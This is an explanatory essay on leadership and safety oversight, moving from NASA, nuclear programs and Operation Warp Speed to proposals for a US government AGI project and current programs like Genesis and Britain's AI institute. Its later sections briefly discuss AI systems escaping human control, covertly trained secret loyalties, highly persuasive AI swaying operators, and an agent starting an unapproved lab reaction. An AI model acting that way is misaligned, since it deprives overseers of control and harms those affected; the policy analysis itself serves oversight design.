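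Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005. That July, on Discovery's first flight after the accident, another large piece of foam came off but missed the shuttle. Griffin then moved technical authority from the warrant holders to the ordinary engineering departments at NASA's field centers. Engineers certified that the requirements were good enough for safe flight, the program manager certified that the shuttle met them, and the safety office checked the manager's claim. These three lines of command met only in the administrator's office. NASA later described three technical authorities: engineering, safety, and health and medicine.

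The new system faced a serious test in June 2006, before Discovery's next flight. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, would not recommend a launch because foam on another part of the tank might still come off. Griffin overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, its crew could wait on the space station for rescue. Scolese and O'Connor accepted this argument about the crew and did not appeal, but they left their objections on the record. Discovery flew on July 4 and returned safely.

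O'Connor had also been NASA's head of safety during Columbia's last flight. When a colleague raised the question of pictures during that flight, he left it to the program's managers. Three years later he objected to a launch in writing, and Griffin, the head of the agency, had to answer him. Griffin may have been wrong to launch, and the good outcome doesn't prove he was right. But in 2006 both he and the public knew that he was taking a risk.

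The shuttle's later record can't show how much difference the reform made. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the remaining 22. If the risk had stayed at 2 in 113, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been (111/113)^22, or about 67 percent. NASA had also redesigned the tank and begun inspecting each shuttle's heat protection in orbit. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, by Dulac, Leveson and colleagues at MIT, describes a simulation of NASA's safety culture that they used to analyze the risks of the new authority. A simulation can help people see how pressure on an organization might build over years, but its results depend on what the modelers assume about the people in it.

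### Normal accidents and high reliability

Sociologists had been arguing since the 1980s about whether any organization can run a dangerous technology safely for long. Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), thought that with some technologies even good managers could not prevent every accident. He was concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, one failure rapidly causes the next and leaves little time to step in. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve and a misleading instrument led trained operators to turn down the cooling the reactor needed.

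Perrow argued that a tightly coupled system needs central control, because people have to respond at once and in a coordinated way, while a complex system needs decentralized control, because only the people close to a strange problem have a chance of working out what is happening. A nuclear power plant needs both, and Perrow did not think an organization could be highly centralized and highly decentralized at the same time. His argument implies that a single powerful manager would handle expected emergencies well and surprises badly. Giving the power to someone else would only move the weakness. Extra safety devices might not help either, because they add parts that can interact. He wanted governments to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

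Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Perrow was too gloomy. They studied air traffic control, an electric power company and the flight decks of nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, where crews launched and landed jets in tight spaces. They called these high-reliability organizations, meaning ones that run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents.

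The Berkeley group found that a carrier's crew could switch between central and local control, which Perrow considered impossible. In quiet periods, officers gave orders and sailors followed written procedures. When flying got busy, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, sometimes a junior sailor, and even the lowest-ranking person on deck could stop a landing. In a well-known story about the carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on deck, where a jet engine could suck it in. Officers diverted the planes already in the air to bases on land while the crew searched. The next day they held a ceremony to commend him.

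This research suggests that a single manager can run a safe program, but only by delegating some decisions. The manager has to pay for training and backup systems that look wasteful in a year without accidents, and has to reward the sailor who reports a missing tool. A manager who insists on approving everything would be dangerous. Rickover only partly fits this description. His representative at Shippingport could shut down the reactor without asking anyone, but Rickover also wanted to read every letter his staff drafted.

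Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender applied the argument to nuclear submarines in a 1995 article, *Culture and High Reliability Organizations*. They thought Rickover's methods worked by creating a culture. Selection, long training and formal ways of speaking gave crews the same habits, so officers could trust a sailor to act correctly without waiting for an order. If Bierly and Spender are right, a founder with unusual power may help build a culture, and the program may later be able to do without such a person. The navy's record since 1982 fits this, though the exam cheating at Charleston shows that some habits were not passed on. The navy's is also only one program, and people study it because it succeeded.

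Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tried to test the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American military's control of nuclear weapons because it should have been an easy case for the optimists. The military had plenty of money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. No weapon had gone off by mistake, but he found many more close calls than the public record suggested.

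In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American air base at Thule, in Greenland. Its crew had been watching the radar station there so that commanders could tell a broken radar from a Soviet attack. The bomber was meant as a backup, but it created a new way for a war to start by accident, because a bomb exploding in the crash might have destroyed the radar and looked like a Soviet attack.

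Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory did better, and he added politics to it. Officers protected their units and careers, and secrecy helped them hide embarrassing events from outsiders and from each other, so the military learned less than it should have. For a single manager, this is the most worrying prediction. A leader with great power over people's careers gives them a reason to hide close calls, and strong loyalty can make them feel good about doing it, so Sagan's theory predicts that the organization will look excellent to its leader.

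La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had misrepresented the Berkeley researchers' position. He said they had set out to describe what unusually careful organizations did, and had never claimed that good organizations could rule out accidents. Sagan's cases may also support the researchers' view, since someone stopped the fighters in Wisconsin.

Both sides have made their theories hard to refute. Perrow's supporters can say that a safe program has not had its accident yet, and the optimists can say that a program that had one was not really a high-reliability organization. The nuclear navy doesn't settle the matter, because Rickover insisted on simple systems and direct control by operators. Perrow could answer that Rickover had reduced the complexity and so did not need to manage it as well. The board drew on both sides, using the Berkeley research to describe the culture that NASA should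 have and Perrow's work to warn against blind faith in backup systems.

Sagan's evidence seems the most useful for someone designing a program. The optimists may be right that very good organizations exist, but leaders can't easily tell whether theirs is one. NASA's managers, for example, sincerely told the board that anyone could stop work over a safety concern.

### Mountains and questionnaires

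Case studies can't show how common a pattern is, so some researchers have used statistics. Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky (2015), in *Hierarchical Cultural Values Predict Success and Mortality in High-Stakes Teams*, studied records of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. They took existing measures of how far people in each country accept differences in power, and compared them with how many climbers reached the summit and how many died.

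Expeditions from more hierarchical countries had more climbers reach the summit, but also more die. In a separate experiment, expert climbers from 27 countries expected teams from a hierarchical culture to coordinate better, but to share less information and feel less safe speaking up. These differences are a plausible explanation for the results, as the researchers suggested. For example, a climber who notices bad weather or a tired teammate might not tell the leader.

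The pattern did not appear among people who climbed alone, which is evidence against the explanation that climbers from hierarchical countries were simply bolder or fitter. The result also held after the researchers allowed for weather and other conditions, countries' characteristics and attitudes toward risk.

But the researchers could not assign climbers to cultures at random, and countries differ in many ways. For example, some governments sponsored expeditions and badly wanted their climbers to reach the summit, which could produce more successes and more deaths regardless of the team's hierarchy. The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because everyone from the same country gets the same hierarchy score. There were about 547 climbers per country, so if just 2 percent of the variation in outcomes came from things that climbers from the same country share, the usual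 formula gives an effective sample of 30,625/(1 + 546 × 0.02), or about 2,600. The study also measured national values rather than each leader's formal power.

The finding still deserves attention because it separates a team's effectiveness from its safety, which people often conflate. A strong hierarchy may help a team deliver and also make it more dangerous, as the Manhattan Project's history roughly suggests. In an article from the business school INSEAD, Swaab advised keeping the hierarchy but changing who controls certain steps. Surgical teams do this when they put a nurse in charge of the safety checklist, which gives someone of lower rank limited technical authority while the surgeon still leads the operation.

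There is much more research on ordinary workplaces, but it deals less with power. In *Safety Leadership* (2013), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, Sharon Clarke examined two leadership styles. Transformational leaders inspire people and encourage them to think for themselves. Active transactional leaders set clear expectations, watch for mistakes and correct them early. Clarke found that transformational leadership was mainly associated with workers taking part in safety, for example by raising concerns, while active transactional leadership was important for getting them to follow the rules. Rickover practiced the transactional style to an extreme, but his program needed people to take part in safety as well as follow the rules.

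In a larger meta-analysis covering 203 samples and 186,440 people, Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) found that a supportive environment was the workplace resource most consistently linked to safety across industries. But much of the research relies on questionnaires in which the same workers describe their boss and their own behavior, and workers who like their boss may rate both favorably. Safe workplaces may also make bosses look good, so the cause can run the other way. Even a correlation of 0.4, which would be strong in this field, accounts for only 16 percent (0.4²) of the variation.

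None of these studies compared programs that gave one person authority over both delivery and technical decisions with programs that split the two. There are too few such programs for statistics, and nobody will assign leaders to them at random. Minor injuries and unsafe habits are common enough to count, but they may have different causes from a rare disaster. The findings make it more believable that people keep quiet under strong hierarchies, but they don't show how a government should divide power in one unusual program.

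### Operation Warp Speed

The United States tried this kind of split during the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2020 President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, a program to deliver a vaccine far faster than any before it. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, chose the science to back, and General Gustave Perna ran manufacturing and distribution. They had billions of dollars, help from the military and access to the top of government. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept the power to decide whether a vaccine was safe and effective enough to use.

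Peter Marks, the FDA's senior vaccine official, had helped conceive the program. Unlike Rickover, he had to choose between helping to develop the vaccines and running the office that would judge them, and he went back to the FDA that May.

Warp Speed saved time mainly by risking money. A company normally waits for large trial results before it pays for mass production. The government paid manufacturers to start making doses while the trials were still running, and would have thrown the doses away if a vaccine had failed. The trials were full-sized, and Pfizer's had more than 43,000 participants. This was a much better way to hurry than Hanford's, which had shortened the cooling time for its fuel and released more radioactive iodine over its neighbors.

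That September the FDA wanted to publish a rule for emergency authorization of vaccines. Companies would have to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the final dose, since most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. The rule would make it almost impossible to authorize a vaccine before the presidential election on November 3. Trump suggested that the rule was political and said that the White House might not approve it, and White House officials held it up for about two weeks. On October 6 the FDA included the two-month standard in papers posted for a public meeting of its outside advisers, and the White House gave way the same day.

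Pfizer applied on November 20. The advisers discussed the evidence in public on December 10 and voted 17 to 4 in favor, with one abstention. The FDA authorized the vaccine the next day. Newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorize it by that evening or resign. Hahn disputed this account. The two months of data had already been collected by then, so the dispute was only about a difference of hours.

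The FDA did not always hold firm that year. In March it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that Trump had promoted, for hospitalized Covid patients, then withdrew the authorization in June because the drug was unlikely to work. In August Hahn exaggerated the benefits of blood plasma treatment, and he apologized. So the agency's legal independence was probably not enough by itself. With the vaccines, it also had a clear standard that the companies already knew, advisers who met in public, and manufacturers who feared that people would refuse a rushed vaccine. In September, nine of the companies had publicly promised not to seek approval without good evidence.

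The program's leaders made mistakes of their own. Slaoui worked as a contractor, which exempted him from some ethics rules, and he kept his shares in GSK, whose vaccine project with Sanofi received federal money. In December Perna promised the states more doses than he could ship, because he had counted doses that had not yet passed final quality checks. He apologized and said the mistake was his alone. The government had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year, but only about 3 million had received a first dose by then. The program had put much more effort into making vaccines than into helping states give them to people.

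The two-month rule could not catch every danger. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in Johnson & Johnson's trial, and a side effect that none of them had could still affect up to about one in 7,300 people. After the FDA authorized that vaccine in February 2021, doctors reported six cases of a rare, serious type of blood clot among roughly 6.8 million recipients. On April 13 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a pause, although the government was still trying to vaccinate the country as fast as it could. They lifted the pause ten days later with a new warning.

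## Proposals for a government AGI project and its leadership, 2019 to 2026

Operation Warp Speed put two men in charge of delivering vaccines and left a separate agency to evaluate the vaccines. Proposals for a government AI program have usually focused much more on delivering AI systems than on evaluating them. The earliest proposals came from naval officers, who admired Rickover largely for getting a nuclear submarine to sea in under eight years.

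### An Admiral Rickover for AI

Hilger (2018), a Navy engineering officer and former submariner, compared military AI to naval nuclear propulsion rather than to the atomic bomb because he expected AI to improve what the services already did. He thought a new technology needed a high-ranking champion to protect the people developing it, as one admiral had protected Rickover early on. He also thought AGI was many decades away.

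Around the start of 2019, two more officers, Connor McLemore and Eric Jimenez, published *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?* in War on the Rocks. They answered that nobody was, since no officer answerable to the chief of naval operations had the job of getting AI into working combat systems. They also wrote that AI projects were losing the competition for money to older programs. *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence in Naval Warfare* (McLemore and Lauzen 2018) put the Navy's budget request for AI and rapid prototyping at only $62.5 million.

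McLemore and Jimenez wanted the chief of naval operations to pick one officer, even a fairly junior one, with a technical background in AI and operational experience. This officer would control the program's structure, its training and who entered it. They also wanted the leader to have a second source of authority outside the Navy, as Rickover had at the Atomic Energy Commission, and suggested the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. They proposed that accountable military staff handle oversight instead of the companies that built the systems. They left out the people outside the Navy who had questioned Rickover, such as the reactor safety committee and the members of Congress who controlled his funding.

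Their safety plan relied mostly on training operators to reject "blind trust of algorithms" and to understand their systems well enough to depart from procedure. For example, switching off a malfunctioning weapon might prevent friendly-fire deaths, but in the middle of a battle it might cause more deaths than it prevented. That is a reasonable point about war, but letting operators depart from procedure is nearly the opposite of Rickover's rule that they follow written steps word for word.

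They also wrote that the nuclear navy had run for over 6,200 reactor-years "without a single radiological incident". This is wrong, because Naval Reactors uses that term for the lesser mistakes it records and learns from. An AI program that tried to match the claimed record would aim to have no mistakes to report, even minor ones it could learn from.

Another article in War on the Rocks called for "a single strong personality" to unify the Navy's many AI offices. It also criticized the Navy for neglecting its officers' technical education just as AI arrived, a problem Rickover would probably have addressed first.

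### The Project

By 2024 the subject had changed from weapons to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to provide trillions of dollars. The companies might stay private and work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

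Aschenbrenner did not say who should lead the project. He wrote that "whoever they put in charge" would have to build AGI quickly, keep out Chinese spies and prevent the AI systems from escaping human control, among other tasks. He illustrated the passage with a photograph of Oppenheimer and Groves.

He had a better developed argument for why the leader should work for the government. Superintelligence would be a weapon, he thought, and no chief executive should command one alone. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government's power for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". (He presumably meant OpenAI, whose board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.)

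In a footnote, Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, so that the project would not be hidden from Congress as the atomic bomb was. But the Senate examines a nominee only once, before the job begins. It confirmed the members of the Atomic Energy Commission, and the commission still secretly helped to carry out the Green Run, the deliberate iodine release of 1949.

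Aschenbrenner's account of safety centers on a hypothetical choice. Tests of whether the AI is trustworthy are ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months would give more confidence. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the current system and is racing ahead with it. Aschenbrenner thought regulators would be too slow for such a year and wanted a serious chain of command to decide. The choice resembles the case of the faulty valve on a larger scale, and he gave nobody outside that chain the job of refusing. He acknowledged that he was not confident a government project would be competent, and that hardly anyone had worked out what its checks and balances should be.

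In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The commission asked for multiyear contracts for AI and data center companies, and for the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies, the modern counterpart of Groves's AAA rating. Its recommendation did not name a leader or an overseer, or mention safety.

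### A four-year appointee

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consulting firm Gladstone AI, paid far more attention to leadership. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They worried that a political appointee with a four-year term "might end up wielding more power than any leader in history".

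They thought AI would make the old problem worse because, if AI systems do most of a project's research, a few people or even one could control its most advanced work. One person might launch a crippling cyberattack without anyone else approving it or even knowing about it. Groves and Rickover depended on large staffs. Oppenheimer could make a colonel at Oak Ridge accept safety advice because the Army needed Los Alamos. A leader whose researchers are mostly AI systems has fewer people who can object, resign or talk to a senator.

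The Harrises wanted checks in place before anyone needed them, including a way to halt the project if spies broke in, if the evidence suggested that nobody could control a superintelligence, or if the oversight itself was failing. They drew on nuclear command, which lets some officers act quickly within narrow limits. An AI project could likewise decide in advance which choices operators may make alone and which need several signatures. They also proposed that nobody should work alone with an AI that tests rated as highly persuasive, since it might talk its operator into something.

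Their most practical suggestion was that overseers should talk to the project's technical researchers "directly and constantly", with legal protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report problems. Dozens of people in government and at AI companies had complained to them that some companies passed information to officials through policy teams, which filtered it. Direct contact would improve even on Rickover's reporting rules, because the news would reach people who did not work for the project's leader.

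They thought the Energy Department would probably have to own the project. But most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run it from day to day, so the companies would do the building. The department would supervise from a distance but closely watch security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The companies would keep most of the delivery authority, and the government would hold something like technical authority. The government would also pay directly for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, so that people working to a deadline would not control those budgets.

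The Energy Department's record with its own weapons plants makes it an awkward choice for this role. The Harrises' strategy also conflicts with their safeguards. They wanted the United States to extend its lead over China "by any means necessary", and they accepted that security would require keeping control within a small group. A leader with those orders would have strong reasons to distrust bad news and few colleagues who could make the leader take it seriously. The Harrises acknowledged that nobody has experience designing such oversight, and they left open how many people should approve a major decision and how to remove a compromised leader.

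### What forecasters expected

Aschenbrenner treated a government project as almost inevitable. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group in Washington, tested that view with a three-hour online workshop, which it described in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. It invited 26 people, and 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy whose experience included the Defense Department, the CIA and an Energy Department laboratory.

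The organizers chose as their milestone an AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times faster, so that a team using it could do in one week what an unaided team does in ten. They avoided the term AGI because they needed a milestone that someone could in principle measure. Participants assumed that such a system first appeared in the United States by the end of 2035, and estimated the chance that it came from a government-led project, meaning one in which the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the resulting system.

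On average, participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34 percent, with forecasters at 28 percent and policy experts at 40. They also gave ranges that they thought had a 90 percent chance of containing an ideal forecaster's answer. These ranges were wide, running on average from 11 to 61 percent. The group divided the 34 percent among five forms of project.

| Form of project | Chance | A doubt that participants raised |
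|---|---|---|
| Several laboratories under government coordination | 14% | Rival companies may not work well together |
| One private contractor | 9% | Officials will not want to pick a winner |
| A government laboratory | 4% | These laboratories lack the talent and computing power |
| A company that the government takes over partway | 4% | Voters and lobbyists would oppose it |
| A company that the government legally compels | 3% | Companies are already trying to build the system |

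Participants gave a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian department, would control a government-led project if it succeeded. Together the two estimates imply about a 16 percent chance (0.34 × 0.46) that a military or intelligence project would reach AGI first. Supporters of military control pointed to the Defense Department's budget and the national security motive, but one participant noted that a military project might have to exclude foreign researchers, who make up much of the staff at the leading companies.

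The organizers also showed participants how often the government had led past American innovations, using 35 cases sorted into five overlapping kinds. The government led 78 percent of the very expensive projects, 63 percent of the ambitious scientific ones, 57 percent of technologies with both helpful and harmful uses, 40 percent of technologies that spread through the whole economy, and 23 percent of past advances in AI. A statistical tool that gave all five kinds equal weight produced an estimate of 59 percent, with a range from 21 to 88.

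Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts because of these cases, but the changes were small on average. The organizers reported that initial forecasts explained 90 percent of the variation in the final ones, though that could also have happened if everyone had moved up together. Participants may have been right to give the history little weight. One pointed out that the government has led fewer technology projects since the Cold War, and the figure for AI itself is the lowest of the five.

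The 34 percent excludes some forms of strong government control over AI. In one example that the organizers said would not count, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can order it to stop, but never does. That power could matter more for safety than ownership does. The organizers also did not ask whether one person would lead a government project, and the workshop's historical cases cover who developed each technology but not how safely.

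### One project or several

The best safety argument for a single project is that it could stop American companies from racing each other. Suppose three companies are about equally advanced, and each thinks its next system needs three more months of testing. A company that waits alone may fall behind the other two, so all three go ahead, even though each would prefer that everyone wait. A single project could take the three months without losing to a domestic rival. Aschenbrenner described this as using some of the country's lead for safety, and he doubted that competing companies could coordinate well enough to do it.

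Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that merging projects would probably reduce this kind of racing, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other. Regulation could slow several companies at once without merging them. Rivals also have reasons to examine each other's systems, and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, called the paper a rough note and was unsure how these effects would balance.

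The history of earlier programs supports its caution. Hanford hurried its plutonium production in 1945, and NASA's managers worried about the schedule during Columbia's last flight, though neither program had a domestic competitor. Ending competition between companies would remove one source of pressure, but a war, a president's promise or a foreign rival can create another.

China would be that rival, and it is hard to predict how a merger would affect the race. Pooling the West's computing power might give the United States a longer lead, and with a long lead it could slow down later, when the systems become more dangerous. But China might respond by pooling its own resources, and the merged project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians had created the project to beat China, they would also find it difficult to explain a pause.

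A single project would also have mixed effects on security. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target, and spying might start earlier.

Forethought's best guess was that a single project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. Competing companies employ people who can recognize a rival's misconduct and have a motive to expose it. Without them, a leader could more easily give AI systems a secret loyalty by covertly training them to serve one person's interests. Competitors' products also give everyone else access to powerful AI. A single project could promise openness and outside review, but only as a policy that the government could reverse.

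Whether a single project is better depends a lot on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Let p be the chance of that happening if several companies compete. Suppose a single project would cut p by a fraction f but add c to the chance that a small group seizes power. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the single project is better only when f × p is greater than c. If f is one fifth, a single project lowers the chance of losing control by 2 percentage points when p is 10 percent and by 10 points when p is 50 percent. Forethought's writers put the risk of losing control below 10 percent and said many others put it higher. Someone who thinks loss of control is likely can accept nearly all of their reasoning and still prefer one project.

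Supporters of a national project can also answer that power will concentrate anyway, and that if one company pulls ahead, its chief executive will face fewer constitutional limits than an official would. This is a good argument against leaving the companies unsupervised, but it does not show that they have to merge. Forethought suggested letting several companies build AI separately but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a much more capable system. That is close to how Warp Speed worked.

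The two sides have since moved further apart. AI Futures' *AI 2040* (2026) proposes that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This would address racing through agreement rather than merger, but it depends on the United States and China keeping to very demanding terms. RAND has advised against committing to any one route yet. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, it wants the United States to fund safety research, ways to verify agreements and crisis planning now, because all of these would be useful whether there is one project or many.

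### Manhattan, Apollo or neither

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, objected to the Manhattan Project model. They warned that a government push for superintelligence could set off a dangerous conflict between the great powers, as Nusca (2025) reports in *The problem with a 'Manhattan Project' for AGI*. If a rival believed it was losing, they expected it to sabotage the project with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually attacks on data centers.

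Groves could hide his factories from Germany and Japan, but the Harrises' interviewees all agreed that nobody could hide a superintelligence project, because it would use so much electricity. The Harrises acknowledged the danger of sabotage but replied that private companies face it too. A rival may indeed not care who owns a data center, but China would find it harder to ignore an official program whose stated aim was to race.

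Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, preferred the Apollo moon program to the Manhattan Project as a model. Craig Martell had been the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 percent of annual US output, or roughly $100 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to one weapon, whereas civilians ran Apollo in public, and its technology found many other uses. Chessen and Martell expected AGI to be useful almost everywhere, so they wanted a program that spread AI through schools, hospitals and small businesses. They thought secrecy would destroy the public trust this required. They also wanted funding for safety research and rigorous testing.

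Apollo is a better model for openness than for safety. It was a race against the Soviet Union to meet a deadline set publicly by a president, and three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in January 1967. A senator then revealed that more than a year earlier NASA had written a harsh review that Congress had not seen of the capsule's builder. Public hearings at least exposed the review within weeks, while Hanford's neighbors waited decades for the plant's records. Chessen and Martell did not say who would lead their program or who could stop it, and a civilian program needs both answers as much as a military one does.

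By 2026 the debate had widened to include public ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of the big AI companies, and news reports described talks between the Trump administration and AI companies about government shares or a split of the profits. Adam Thierer opposed both ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He called outright ownership "hard" nationalization and shares or profit deals "soft" nationalization, and argued that both would let officials choose which firms and technical ideas survive. He preferred broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

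Rickover's program only partly supports Thierer's argument, since it shut out rival reactor designs but standardization made it safer. Thierer's "soft" forms matter less for safety than the label suggests, because owning half of a company's shares would give the government money and votes but not an engineer who can judge a failed test.

Officials have still kept using the nuclear comparison. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In a Caixin column (2026) whose Chinese title means "No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project", the historian Adam Tooze objected that the comparison makes the situation look tidier than it is. Private companies created today's AI out of the technology and business of search engines and advertising. Groves started with a government program and hired contractors for it. The leader of an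 AGI project would have to bargain for much of what Groves could order, because the project would start with companies that already have products, investors and plans of their own.

Gibbons finds the nuclear analogy useful in one respect, as a warning about giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make the final decision to release a model that others may use to do great harm. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep the "nuclear button" away from chief executives and trusted the government's chain of command instead, but that chain also begins with one person. The usual defense of the president's sole authority is that missiles could arrive within half an hour, whereas even in Aschenbrenner's hardest case the leader is deciding whether to wait three months, which leaves time to ask someone else.

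## Who leads government AI programs, 2023 to December 2026

By early December 2026 the United States had not announced the kind of government AGI project that Aschenbrenner predicted, but two officials led national AI efforts. Darío Gil, an under secretary at the Energy Department, directed a program that applies AI to scientific research. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chaired a task force that deals with AI companies. Neither had anything like Rickover's powers. Three years earlier, Britain had given one man a role closer to that of a single leader, though his job was to test AI rather than build it.

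### Britain's AI taskforce

In June 2023 the British government made Ian Hogarth chair of a taskforce on frontier AI (the most capable models), which had an initial budget of £100 million. Ministers copied the arrangement from the Covid vaccine taskforce, whose chair had reported directly to the prime minister. Hogarth reported to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the technology secretary. He was a technology investor who had argued in the *Financial Times* that April for slowing the race to "God-like AI". He agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies building frontier models.

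Sunak's backing probably helped most with hiring. According to Hogarth, the technology department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he started. Within months he had recruited experienced people from universities and AI companies.

In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. At a summit at Bletchley Park that month, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release, but no law required them to. In April 2024 Politico reported that several companies had not given the institute this access. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In February 2025 a new British government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or free speech.

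The institute has the kind of technical staff Rickover wanted at headquarters, and they don't work for the companies whose models they test. But it is not a regulator and cannot block a release. In the case of the faulty valve, it would be a skilled inspector who enters the plant by invitation. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board cannot close a plant either, but unlike the institute, it has a legal right to see the documents.

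### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, as an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Its leadership is much less concentrated than that comparison suggests. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) makes the secretary of energy responsible for carrying out the program and lets the secretary choose a political appointee to run it day to day. The president's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies.

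The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists Darío Gil as the program's director. Gil has a strong technical background as an engineer who used to run IBM's research division, according to Nuwer's *Darío Gil* (2026). However, he works under the energy secretary, Chris Wright, and shares the program's leadership with the science adviser, Michael Kratsios.

The order requires the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in a single platform. Researchers will use it to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The administration hopes to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

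Genesis applies AI to science. Neither the order nor the Department of Energy's list of new awards in October sets AGI as a goal. The department's recent announcements use the term "super intelligence" because the administration has told agencies since September to say it instead of "artificial intelligence". *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists projects to simulate a fusion device, predict the shapes of RNA molecules, design enzymes and manage underground geothermal reservoirs. One team led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory wants AI to design and run particle accelerators, which is ambitious but would automate only one kind of machine.

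The order does mention speeding up "AI development" as well as its use, and Genesis's partners include AI companies. Better chips or research agents could also help people trying to build AGI. Still, Genesis is far from the program to race for AGI that the US-China commission had asked for a year earlier.

The order requires the platform to follow rules on classified information, cybersecurity and the supply chain, and the department must vet outside users and control what data they can reach. Almost nothing in the order addresses whether the AI systems themselves behave safely. The closest provision requires the secretary to review the department's robotic laboratories, along with the "technical and operational standards" that AI-directed experiments would need.

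Suppose an AI agent running a robotic chemistry laboratory starts a reaction that nobody approved. The laboratory's ordinary safety rules presumably still apply to the chemicals. But the order doesn't require anyone to test the agent for this kind of behavior beforehand, and it doesn't name a person who can switch off similar agents at other laboratories. The secretary must report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users, discoveries and partnerships, but the order doesn't require the report to cover accidents or near misses.

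This gap is more serious in biology, because a model that helps design drugs may also help design poisons. LawAI, a legal research institute, saw the order as a good opportunity to modernize oversight of such research. In *The Genesis Mission*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned that models trained on sensitive government data could leak dangerous knowledge, and noted that the order recognizes the conflict between security and openness but provides no framework for managing it.

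### Gil's budget

While Groves got his top priority rating by threatening to go to the president, Gil has to persuade Congress, and he told FedScoop that doing so was the biggest priority in his life. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis and industry partners another $2.5 billion, including computing time and access to AI models.

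Gil controls only part of these large sums. The other agencies have their own priorities, and computing time donated by a company is usually most valuable to people who use that company's products. The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft from November would allow at most about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Congress had not yet passed a budget, and the department was running on temporary funding due to expire on December 11.

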